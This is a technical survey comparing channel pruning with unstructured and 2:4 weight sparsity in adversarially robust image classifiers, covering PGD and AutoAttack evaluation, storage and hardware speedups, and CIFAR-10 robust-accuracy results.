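# Channel Pruning and Weight Sparsity in Adversarially Robust Neural Networks

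## Adversarial training and the ways to prune a network

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. This section covers classifiers that are convolutional neural networks, which hold millions of adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in layers. Pruning shrinks such a network by deleting some of its weights, usually so that it fits on a device with little memory or power. A network is adversarially robust if it still returns the right label when somebody deliberately alters the picture slightly. Pruning and robustness conflict to some degree, since robust networks seem to need more weights than ordinary ones. How badly they conflict depends partly on which weights are removed. Channel pruning deletes whole channels of a layer and leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network, while weight sparsity sets individual weights to zero and leaves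 each layer at its original size.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Suppose a classifier gives each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and picks the class with the highest score, and suppose it correctly labels the image $x$ as class $c$. An adversarial example, in the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a valid image $z$ close to $x$ that the classifier gets wrong:

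$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The norm here is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows a shift of up to eight levels. This is the usual limit on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The usual limit on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, is 4/255. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), two of the main papers on pruning robust networks, use these limits.

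To find such an image, an attacker climbs the network's loss, the number that training tries to make small. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way. Starting from a random point within the limit, it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the true label and $\alpha$ a step size. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that has strayed beyond $\epsilon$. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

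Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation $\delta$ for one image, and the outer minimization is the search for weights that still do well under it. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights (seven steps of size 2/255 in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments) and then updates the weights by gradient descent on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for real networks, because the loss has kinks and PGD only approximates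 the maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. The inner attack must be reasonably strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation limits, the networks overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness against PGD.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, and a reported figure means little unless the attack is named. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Any attack can miss adversarial examples, so each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

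PGD can miss a great many. Croce and Hein trace its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to numerical zero when a network is extremely confident. A network can look robust simply because its scores are large. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them to a particular defence:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
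- APGD on a different loss, which divides the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores changes nothing.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Croce and Hein applied this test to 49 published non-randomised models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For an ImageNet model at a perturbation size of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6%. For one CIFAR-10 defence, it fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack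 Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences that lists each defence's AutoAttack accuracy separately from the best known estimate of its robust accuracy.

Pruning papers, too, often measure robustness with attacks weaker than AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. They then pruned networks again using the available code. TwinRep's original paper reported 49.3% robust accuracy under PGD for ResNet18 (a common 18-layer network) at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, while the new run gave 42.9% under AutoAttack. Some of that gap may come from the re-pruning rather than the attack, and for some other methods the original and new sparsities also differ slightly. Still, the gap is large compared with the differences between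 methods, since nine of the ten weight-pruning methods in the benchmark are within 5.4 points of one another on that network at that sparsity.

The ranking of pruning methods also depends on the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. When Piras and colleagues varied it for their three best weight-pruning methods, one was ahead at small limits, another in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA at large limits. So "more robust" in a comparison of pruned networks nearly always means more robust at one particular $\epsilon$.

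### What a mask removes

A convolutional layer takes a stack of number grids, the input channels, and produces another stack, the output channels. Each output channel comes from one filter, which has a small square of weights, called a kernel, for every input channel. The filter slides over the input, and at each position it multiplies its weights by the input values they cover and adds the products. The layer's weights therefore form a four-way table indexed by output channel, input channel, height and width. A layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels has 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 73,728 weights, 576 in each filter.

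A mask is a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight table. The network multiplies the two entry by entry, so a zero removes a weight and a one keeps it. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, so 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Some papers quote the fraction kept instead, and Zhao and Wressnegger's "compression rate" of 0.001 is 99.9% sparsity. The pruning patterns restrict where the zeros may fall.

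Unstructured pruning has no restriction. Any of the 73,728 entries may go, and the survivors can lie anywhere.

N:M sparsity allows at most N non-zero weights in every group of M consecutive weights. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, keep the N weights with the largest absolute values in each group. Under 2:4 sparsity, a group of 0.3, −0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 becomes 0, −0.9, 0 and 0.5. They illustrate the pattern on a matrix with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel, where the groups run along the rows. In a convolutional layer, the groups can likewise run along the input channels at a fixed position in the kernel. A 2:4 layer is at least 50% sparse, and its zeros are spread evenly.

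Column pruning removes the weight at one position, given by input channel, height and width, from every filter in a layer. The example layer has 576 such positions, and pruning one removes 128 weights. The number of output channels stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu et al., 2019) compares column pruning with unstructured and filter pruning in adversarially trained networks.

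Channel pruning removes a whole filter and the output channel it produces. Some papers call this filter pruning.

| Pattern | Smallest removal in a 128 × 64 × 3 × 3 layer | Output channels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 1 weight | 128 |
| 2:4 | 2 weights in each group of 4, in every group | 128 |
| Column | 128 weights, one from each filter | 128 |
| Channel | 576 weights, one whole filter | 127 |

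The table understates both the damage and the saving from channel pruning, because deleting a channel also affects the next layer. Suppose that layer has 256 filters with 3-by-3 kernels. Each filter contains 128 kernels, one for each channel that the example layer produces. If channel 17 is deleted, the seventeenth kernel in all 256 filters has no input, which makes another 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights useless. Deleting one channel therefore removes 2,880 weights in total, most of them in the next layer. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, delete these kernels along with the filter, as well as the weights for the lost channel in the batch normalisation step that follows (a rescaling of each channel). They then copy the remaining weights into a new, smaller network with no zeros to skip.

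Pruning a layer can also make filters in the previous layer unnecessary. *Induced Feature Selection by Structured Pruning* (2023) describes shared-kernel pruning, which removes the same kernel from every filter of a layer. The layer then no longer uses the input channel those kernels read, so the filter in the previous layer that produces it is useless too. This is why Ye and colleagues treat channel pruning and filter pruning as equivalent. Column pruning likewise removes an input channel when it removes all nine of that channel's columns.

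Residual networks, such as the ResNets in most of these experiments, complicate channel pruning. Their shortcut connections add a block's input to its output channel by channel, so the two must have matching channels. Li and colleagues could prune the first layer of a two-layer block freely, but in the second layer they had to remove the same channels as in the shortcut, which they chose based on the shortcut's filters. A mask over individual weights avoids this constraint because it doesn't change the number of channels.

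### Choosing the mask

Adversarial training and the mask combine into one problem. For a network with $p$ weights and a target sparsity $s$, the mask may keep at most $k = \lfloor p(1-s) \rfloor$ of them, and Piras and colleagues write the search for the best one as

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m, \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i).$$

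Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $\odot$ is the entrywise product. Without the inner maximum, this is ordinary pruning. Channel pruning also requires the mask to be constant across each filter, so every mask it allows is also allowed in unstructured pruning.

Nobody finds the best pruning mask exactly, because there are too many possible masks to search and gradient descent can't adjust values that must be either 0 or 1. The approach that takes the least compute is to keep the weights of largest magnitude and hope that the small ones didn't matter. Ye and colleagues instead keep a second copy of the weights that must follow the chosen sparsity pattern. They alternate between adversarial training, with a penalty for differing from the copy, and rebuilding the copy by keeping the largest filters, columns or single weights. Because the same algorithm can produce all three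 patterns, it is useful for comparing them.

Sehwag and colleagues give every weight a learnable importance score. On the forward pass the network uses only the weights with the top scores, and on the backward pass the adversarial loss updates all the scores, including those of weights not currently in use. With random initial scores the method did worse than magnitude pruning at moderate sparsities, so they set the initial scores in proportion to the trained weights. On VGG16 (a plain 16-layer network without shortcuts) and CIFAR-10, at 99% sparsity, this gave 41.7% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, against 34.1% for magnitude pruning and 51.9% for the unpruned network. These results should be treated with some caution because Sehwag and colleagues trained with extra data. When Piras and colleagues reran the method in 2024 without the extra data and under AutoAttack, they got 35.6%.

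Most of this work follows a three-stage procedure:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Choose the mask, with the weights frozen if the method learns scores.
3. Fix the mask and train the surviving weights adversarially for some more epochs (passes through the training data), to win back accuracy.

Zhao and Wressnegger, for example, spend 20 epochs on the second stage and 100 on the third for CIFAR-10. They think the staged procedure remains the most common because it can directly use any improvement in adversarial training. It accounts for 15 of the 26 methods in Piras and colleagues' survey. Starting from a large trained network does seem to help, since a 99% sparse VGG16 that Sehwag and colleagues trained from scratch reached only 24.6% accuracy under the same PGD attack. More recent work has mostly adjusted the middle stage. *S2AP* (2025), for instance, looks for scores that can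 change slightly without raising the adversarial loss much, and applies the idea to structured pruning as well.

Pruning before training selects a sparse subnetwork, usually with a short adversarial training run, and then trains only that subnetwork. Pruning during training learns the mask and the weights together in a single adversarial run. It often restores some deleted weights while removing others to keep the sparsity constant.

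## What each pattern saves in size, operations and running time

A fair comparison of channel pruning and weight pruning needs two pruned networks that match on some measure, such as the number of remaining weights, the bytes those weights occupy, the number of multiplications or the running time on a given device. Networks that match on one measure can easily differ on the others, and papers on robust pruning don't all use the same one.

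### Counting weights and operations

A convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. If every layer in the network loses half its channels, this one loses half of its filters and half of the kernels in each remaining filter, which leaves 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights. So "50% channel pruning" removes about 75% of the parameters.

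Keeping a fraction $c$ of the channels in every layer keeps about $c^2$ of the weights. The first and last layers are exceptions, because the first takes the image's three colour channels as input and the last needs one output per class. These two layers usually hold few of the weights.

To keep 10% of the weights, channel pruning must keep $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the channels. Keeping 81 of the 256 channels leaves 81 × 81 × 9 = 59,049 weights.

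Removing 90% of the filters in every layer leaves the example layer with 26 channels and 6,084 weights, about 1% of the original. Removing 90% of the individual weights leaves about 59,000. Both networks can be reported as 90% pruned, although one is about ten times the size of the other. A fair unstructured comparison for the filter-pruned network would have 99% sparsity.

If a team prunes only the channels inside each two-layer block of a residual network and leaves the shortcut at full width, each layer in the block loses either input or output channels, but not both. Its weights then shrink by a factor of $c$ rather than $c^2$, so removing 90% of the inner channels removes 90% of the block's weights.

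Robustness papers sometimes confuse the share of channels pruned with the share of parameters removed. In *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021) learn a channel mask during adversarial training and compare the result with Ye and colleagues' method on ResNet20 and CIFAR-10. Their abstract describes the setting as an 85% reduction in parameters, but their list of contributions describes it as 85% channel pruning. An 85% reduction in parameters leaves 15% of the weights, while pruning 85% of the channels in every layer would leave a little over 2%.

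Operations are the multiplications a layer performs, each followed by an addition. Every weight takes part in one multiplication at each position of the output grid, so Vemparala and colleagues compute the operations as the number of weights times the height and width of the output:

$$\text{operations} = H \cdot W \cdot K^2 \cdot C_{in} \cdot C_{out},$$

where $K$ is the kernel width and $C_{in}$ and $C_{out}$ are the channels that remain. Within one layer, any pruning pattern therefore saves the same share of operations as of weights, at least on paper. Across a whole network the two shares can differ a lot. In the usual ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels works on a 32-by-32 grid, while one with 512 of each works on a 4-by-4 grid. The wide layer has 64 times as many weights, and both perform about 37.7 million operations. The four main layers of the 512-channel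 stage hold about 74% of the network's weights but do only about 24% of the work. A mask that takes most of its zeros from that stage can reach a high sparsity and still leave most of the operations in place.

The values that pass between layers also take up memory. A layer with 256 channels on an 8-by-8 grid produces 16,384 values for each image. Pruning the layer to 81 channels reduces this to 5,184, but masking individual weights leaves it at 16,384, however sparse the layer is, because every channel still exists.

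### What the indices cost

A channel-pruned layer is stored as an ordinary, smaller table. A layer with unstructured sparsity must also store the positions of its remaining weights, or else store the zeros.

The most common format is compressed sparse row (CSR). It treats the layer as a matrix with one row per filter, here 256 rows of 2,304 entries, and stores each surviving weight together with its column number. A short list marks where each row begins. Column numbers up to 2,304 don't fit in 8 bits, so each takes 16. If the weights are 8-bit numbers, as they often are in deployed networks, each column number takes twice as much space as the weight it locates. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021), NVIDIA's description of its sparse hardware, puts this overhead at up to 200%.

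A simpler record is a bitmap, with one bit for every original position that says whether a weight survives there. Its size doesn't depend on sparsity. For the example layer it takes 73.7 kB. The dense layer with 8-bit weights takes 590 kB, and the pruned versions compare as follows:

| Weights removed | CSR | Bitmap | Channel pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 886 kB | 369 kB | 295 kB |
| 90% | 178 kB | 133 kB | 59 kB |
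| 99% | 19 kB | 80 kB | 6 kB |

With 8-bit weights, a layer stored in CSR is larger than the unpruned layer at 50% sparsity and breaks even at about 67%. At 99% sparsity, a bitmap is wasteful because most of its space is used to record zeros. CSR's indices add proportionally less to the size of a layer with 32-bit weights, so a 90% sparse layer takes 15% of its dense size, compared with 30% for 8-bit weights.

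2:4 sparsity needs less index data than CSR because each remaining weight can only be in one of four positions, which takes 2 bits to record. Mishra and colleagues calculate that a group of four 16-bit weights takes 64 bits when dense and 36 when compressed, a saving of 44%. For 8-bit weights the saving is 38%.

### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

Applying a mask doesn't speed up a network by itself. The zeros are still stored in an ordinary table, and a GPU's dense routines multiply by them like any other number. Skipping them requires storing the layer in a compressed format and using a different routine, which tends to be slow on GPUs.

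NVIDIA gives three reasons why unstructured pruning gains so little: scattered data makes poor use of vector and matrix instructions, it makes poor use of memory, and the indices take up space. A GPU is fast because it multiplies whole blocks of neighbouring numbers at once. In a sparse row of the example layer, however, three consecutive surviving weights might belong to columns 17, 403 and 1,188. The program has to read each index before it knows which input value to fetch, and then fetches a whole stretch of memory to use a few bytes of it. Rows also differ in length, so some of the GPU's processors finish early and wait. Mishra and colleagues conclude from earlier work that the gain from unstructured pruning is negligible and sometimes negative, even at 95% sparsity.

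In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of published implementations of the sparse routines on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, and a 24-core AMD EPYC 7402 processor. The test matrices included 2,680 weight matrices from networks after unstructured pruning, at sparsities from 50% to 98%. All arithmetic used 32-bit numbers. When the dense matrix had 128 columns, the GPU routines reached on average about 2.5% of the A100's theoretical peak speed on dense matrices, and the CPU routines reached about 20% of the processor's dense peak.

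A layer with 90% sparsity needs a tenth of the multiplications. A sparse routine running at 2.5% of peak speed would therefore take roughly four times as long as a dense routine running at peak, and one running at 20% would take roughly half as long. This comparison makes the sparse routines look slightly worse than they are, because real dense routines don't quite reach peak speed either. On the GPU, raising the number of columns from 32 to 1,024 made the sparse routines up to ten times faster on the pruned-network matrices. In a convolutional layer with an 8-by-8 output, each image supplies 64 columns, so reaching 1,024 takes a batch of 16 images.

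Higher sparsity reduces running time by less than it reduces the number of operations. Between the least and the most sparse matrices tested, the number of operations fell by a factor of about 25, but throughput (operations per second) also fell, by a factor of about 12 on the GPU and 5.5 on the CPU. Running time therefore fell only by about half on the GPU and by a factor of four or five on the CPU. CPU throughput stayed fairly steady up to 80% sparsity, then fell quickly. The CPU also benefited from having all the pruned-network matrices fit in its cache. On larger matrices from graph data, which didn't fit, its speed dropped about sixfold.

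Chips designed for sparse networks can do better, but they need circuits that distribute the surviving weights evenly and extra memory for the indices. Vemparala and colleagues cite these requirements to explain why irregular pruning saves less on general-purpose hardware than it does in theory.

### How 2:4 hardware skips zeros

Since the Ampere generation of 2020, NVIDIA GPUs have included Sparse Tensor Cores, matrix units that accept weights in the compressed 2:4 format. This format restricts the sparsity pattern so that the amount of work is always known in advance.

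The compressed form of the group 0, −0.9, 0, 0.5 contains the values −0.9 and 0.5 and their positions, 1 and 3 (counting from zero). To multiply the group by four input values, the core uses the positions to select the two matching inputs and performs two multiplications instead of a dense core's four. Every group takes the same amount of space and work, so the core can read long stretches of memory at a time, and no processor has to wait for a longer row to finish. The A100's peak rate rises from 624 to 1,248 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers and from 312 to 624 trillion for 16-bit numbers. It has no sparse mode for full 32-bit arithmetic.

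The speedup can't exceed that doubling. If a group contains three zeros, the format still stores two values, one of them a zero, and the core still performs two multiplications. So a 90% sparse network that satisfies the 2:4 rule runs no faster than a 50% sparse one. Many 90% sparse networks probably come close to satisfying the rule. If the nonzero weights were scattered at random, only about 550 of the example layer's 147,456 groups would have more than two of them, and deleting about 1% of the layer's nonzero weights would make those groups comply. Trained masks aren't random, and they may concentrate nonzero weights in certain filters or channels, so the number of groups that break the rule could be much higher.

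The format also limits the shape of a layer. In 2021, NVIDIA's libraries required the inner dimension of the multiplication to be a multiple of 16 for 16-bit numbers and of 32 for 8-bit integers. For a convolution, this dimension is the number of input channels times the kernel area. The full layer's inner dimension of 2,304 meets both requirements, but pruning to 81 channels reduces it to 729, which meets neither. Anyone combining the two kinds of pruning therefore has to choose channel counts that satisfy the requirement.

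The 2:4 pattern mainly speeds up the forward pass. Computing gradients requires multiplying by the transposed weight matrix, where, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the zeros lie along the wrong dimension for the hardware to exploit. About half of the passes in adversarial training and PGD attacks compute gradients, so a 2:4 network that runs faster in deployment won't necessarily be faster to train or attack.

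### Measured speedups

When multiplying large matrices, 2:4 sparsity comes close to its theoretical twofold speedup. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SlideSparse*, timed 2:4 multiplication against NVIDIA's dense library. On an A100 with 8-bit integers and 16,384 input vectors, the 2:4 version was 2.03 to 2.08 times as fast. On the newer B200 it was 6.25 to 6.38 times as fast, but this is misleading because the dense 8-bit routine used for comparison isn't yet well optimised for that chip.

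Smaller matrix multiplications speed up less. On the A100, Mishra and colleagues found that the speedup approached two only for large matrices, which involve more arithmetic per byte read from memory. The input vectors in Shao and colleagues' test were tokens (pieces of text) in a language model. The example layer would need a batch of 256 images to supply 16,384 input vectors. A camera that classifies one image at a time supplies only 64, so the speedup would probably be well below two.

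Sparsity speeds up a whole network less than a single matrix multiplication, since normalisation, data movement and other steps take as long as before. *2:4 Sparse Llama FP8* (Marques, Kurtić and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 30% lower latency (the time one request takes) and 20% higher throughput from sparsity alone, for a language model on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. Doubling the speed of steps that take up 60% of the running time would give the same 30% reduction. The figures come from a company that was selling sparse models. Other reports combine sparsity with quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits and also speeds up the model. NVIDIA, for example, cites a gain of 1.3 to 1.8 times in Tencent's services from the two together, so the gain from sparsity alone is unclear.

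Milder patterns can also save running time. Shao and colleagues wanted to use 6:8 sparsity, which removes only a quarter of the weights, because 2:4 had badly damaged the language models they tested. Sparse Tensor Cores don't support 6:8, so the researchers cover each group of eight weights with three overlapping windows of four, at positions 0–3, 2–5 and 4–7. Each window holds up to two non-zero weights, and any that don't fit pass to the next window. Together the three windows can hold all six remaining weights in valid 2:4 form. The hardware processes twelve positions instead of eight, but at twice the speed, so the expected speedup is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times. Shao and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.33 times on the complete language model Qwen2.5-7B, running on an A100 with 8-bit integers and sequences of about 8,000 tokens. With 16-bit numbers on Blackwell GPUs, the multiplication step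 ran only 1.10 to 1.23 times as fast.

There is less timing evidence for channel-pruned networks, perhaps because everyone expects a smaller dense network to run faster. Mishra and colleagues cite a twofold speedup for a channel-pruned ResNet-50 that lost nearly 1.5% accuracy, but they name no device, so the figure may be a ratio of operation counts rather than a measured time. Vemparala and colleagues state their main results as reductions in operations, such as 80% for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. Running time can fall by less than the operation count because memory traffic shrinks more slowly than arithmetic. Halving the channels removes three quarters of the multiplications but only half of the values that pass between layers.

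| What ran | Theoretical speedup | Measured | Device and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:4 multiplication, 8-bit | 2 | 2.03–2.08 | A100, 16,384 input vectors |
| 2:4 language model, FP8 | 2 | 30% lower latency, 20% higher throughput | Hopper GPUs, averages |
| 6:8 Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1.33 | 1.33 | A100, about 8,000 tokens |
| Unstructured multiplication, 32-bit | 10 at 90% sparsity | About 2.5% of dense peak speed | A100, 128 columns |
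| Unstructured multiplication, 32-bit | 10 at 90% sparsity | About 20% of dense peak speed | 24-core EPYC 7402, 128 columns |

In a comparison with a sparse network, the allowed width of the channel-pruned network depends on which quantity the two must match. The next table gives the number of channels, out of 256, that the example layer can keep and still match its sparse counterpart. It assumes 8-bit weights, a bitmap or 2:4 index, and running time proportional to operations.

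| Sparse rival | Equal weights | Equal bytes | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% unstructured | 81 | 121 | 256 |
| 2:4 | 181 | 202 | 181 |

The 256 in the top row applies when the unstructured network runs on ordinary dense routines, where its zeros save nothing. Anyone concerned only with speed on such a GPU should therefore compare the 90% sparse network with the unpruned one. Papers usually compare networks with the same number of weights, which is the strictest condition for channel pruning in the top row.

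### Which chips and runtimes support sparsity

Channel-pruned networks run unchanged on any processor and in any standard framework, as Tasou and colleagues note. Zhong, You and colleagues (2023), in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, achieve the same compatibility with a finer pattern. They delete groups of kernels so that the remaining kernels form a dense grouped convolution, which common libraries already include.

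More hardware now supports 2:4 sparsity. Shao and colleagues ran it on six NVIDIA GPUs from Ampere to the current Blackwell generation, including consumer cards. AMD later added support in its MI300 series of data-centre GPUs. According to AMD's *hipSPARSELt features for the Instinct MI300 series*, the hipSPARSELt library accelerates 2:4 matrices in two 16-bit formats and in 8-bit integers. AMD supports 8-bit floating-point numbers only on its later gfx950 chips. Ordinary CPUs have no equivalent circuits, so a 2:4 network takes up less memory on them but usually runs no faster.

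Software support has moved in the other direction, at least for language models. In June 2025, Tuli, Sikka and colleagues were still promoting sparse models in *Axolotl meets LLM Compressor*, promising up to three times faster inference from sparsity and quantization combined. The models were to run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which supported 2:4 on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. By June 2026 the vLLM project had removed 2:4 support from its compression tool, citing "lack of hardware support and user interest" in *What is LLM Compressor?*. The hardware reason is odd, given those GPUs, and Shao and colleagues had got 2:4 working in vLLM a few months earlier with their own extension.

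An image classifier with 2:4 sparsity would normally run on TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, which added 2:4 support in version 8.0 in 2021. At the end of 2025, Tasou and colleagues still described TensorRT, together with NVIDIA's model optimizer, as the usual way to run 2:4 networks at full speed.

DeepSparse, from the company Neural Magic, was the best-known commercial runtime for networks with unstructured sparsity. It ran them on ordinary x86 processors by skipping zeros and keeping the active data in the processor's cache. Red Hat bought Neural Magic in January 2025, and Neural Magic ended development and support of DeepSparse on 2 June 2025. The survey by Tasou and colleagues, published six months later, still lists it as an option. Most of the remaining options are lower-level, such as the sparse matrix libraries from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA, which a developer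 has to connect to the network. Intel's OpenVINO is also available, and can keep sparse weights compressed in memory to reduce the traffic between memory and processor.

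## Robust accuracy at matched compression on CIFAR-10

In nearly every comparison on CIFAR-10, channel pruning loses more robust accuracy than unstructured pruning at the same stated rate. The size of the gap depends on whether the rate counts filters or weights, since removing 90% of a network's filters leaves it far smaller than removing 90% of its weights. When the pruned networks have roughly the same number of weights, the gap usually shrinks to a few percentage points, and for some pruning methods it disappears.

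### The 2019 comparisons

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, adversarially trained a VGG16 and then removed either its smallest weights or its smallest filters, with no further training. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 43.3% before pruning. It fell by 5% of that value, or about two points, at a pruning rate of 49% with weight pruning and 28% with channel pruning. Clean accuracy had the same relative loss at slightly higher pruning rates, 59% and 34% respectively.

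The structured mask used by Sehwag and colleagues has one entry per filter, so the 28% probably counts filters. If every layer loses 28% of its filters, the network keeps 0.72², or 52%, of its weights and loses 48%, almost the same as the 49% for unstructured pruning. For clean accuracy, the same calculation converts 34% to 56%, compared with 59% for unstructured pruning. They don't make this conversion, and they describe a network at a 90% structured rate as ten times smaller, which is right only if the rate counts weights. On that reading, unstructured pruning had a large advantage. In a smaller network trained for provable robustness at 2/255, both patterns reached the 5% loss at the same stated rate, 49%.

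Pruning without retraining fails quickly. At a 50% pruning rate, VGG16 had 40.0% robust accuracy with unstructured pruning and 19.0% with channel pruning, and at 75% the channel-pruned network did no better than guessing. So Sehwag and colleagues also pruned in 40 small steps, with five epochs of adversarial training after each. The table gives their VGG16 results in percent. The unpruned network had 43.3% robust accuracy and 81.6% clean accuracy.

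| Pruning rate | Robust (PGD), unstructured | Robust (PGD), channel | Clean, unstructured | Clean, channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 45.3 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| 75% | 40.8 | 47.6 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| 90% | 39.8 | 41.6 | 78.4 | 69.0 |

Channel pruning has the higher robust accuracy in every row, and at 50% and 75% its robust accuracy is also higher than the unpruned network's. But its clean accuracy is lower, by more than nine points at 90%. (For the 75% channel-pruned network, another table in the same paper gives a clean accuracy of 75.5% instead of 78.5%.) Adversarially trained networks generally trade one kind of accuracy against the other, so the channel-pruned VGG16 may just be at a different point on that trade-off. On Wide-ResNet-28-5, a residual network with five times the usual number of channels, channel pruning at 90% did worse on both measures, with 34.3% robust and 64.4%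 clean accuracy against 39.7% and 84.5%.

Ye and colleagues, also in 2019, used one algorithm to prune filters, columns or single weights from VGG16 and ResNet18. They pruned the full networks, which they call size 16, to sizes 8, 4, 2 and 1. Pruning single weights gave the best clean and robust accuracy, followed by column pruning and then filter pruning.

They published this comparison as curves. Piras and colleagues later listed some of the values, apparently by reading them off the plot, since they are all whole numbers. At size 1, robust accuracy under PGD was 47% for ResNet18 with unstructured pruning and 39% with filter pruning. For VGG16, it was 45% and 35%.

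But size 1 probably means different things for the two patterns. In filter pruning, the size multiplies the number of filters in every layer, so size 1 keeps a sixteenth of the filters and about 1/256 of the weights. In unstructured pruning, the constraint is on the number of weights in each layer, and Piras and colleagues take size 1 to mean 93.75% sparsity, which keeps a sixteenth of the weights. Ye and colleagues are unlikely to have matched the narrow network by keeping 1/256 of the weights here too, or about 99.6% sparsity. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran the same method on ResNet18, they got 42.3% under ten-step PGD at 99% sparsity and 20.6% at 99.9%, so a score of 47% at 99.6% would fall outside that range.

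If size 1 means a sixteenth of the weights for unstructured pruning, it should be compared with filter pruning to size 4, which leaves the same number of weights. The curves for filter pruning at that size show robust accuracy of 44% for ResNet18 and 41% for VGG16, which reduces the gaps between the two methods from 8 and 10 points to 3 and 4. The ResNet18 gap might be smaller still, because Ye and colleagues report 47.2% in a separate table for a ResNet filter-pruned from size 16 to size 4.

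### The 2024 benchmark

One algorithm can't settle the question, because pruning methods differ from one another about as much as the patterns do. Piras and colleagues reran the public code for ten unstructured and four channel-pruning implementations under the same conditions. They used two networks, two datasets and three pruning rates per pattern, which makes 168 models, and tested each one with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. Because they expected channel pruning to fail at lower rates, they pruned channels at 50%, 75% and 90% and individual weights at 90%, 95% and 99%, so the two patterns share only the 90% rate.

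Four methods come in both forms:

- Robust-ADMM is the method of Ye and colleagues.
- HARP, by Zhao and Wressnegger, learns a separate rate for each layer.
- PwoA retrains the pruned network to imitate the unpruned one.
- TwinRep comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues, in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (2023). It treats each weight as the product of two numbers during training.

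This is their AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the shared 90% rate:

| Method | ResNet18, unstructured | ResNet18, channel | VGG16, unstructured | VGG16, channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ADMM | 43.68 | 37.30 | 39.92 | 31.79 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 41.59 | 42.83 | 35.62 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.56 | 30.49 | 18.39 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 44.30 | 41.84 | 42.14 |

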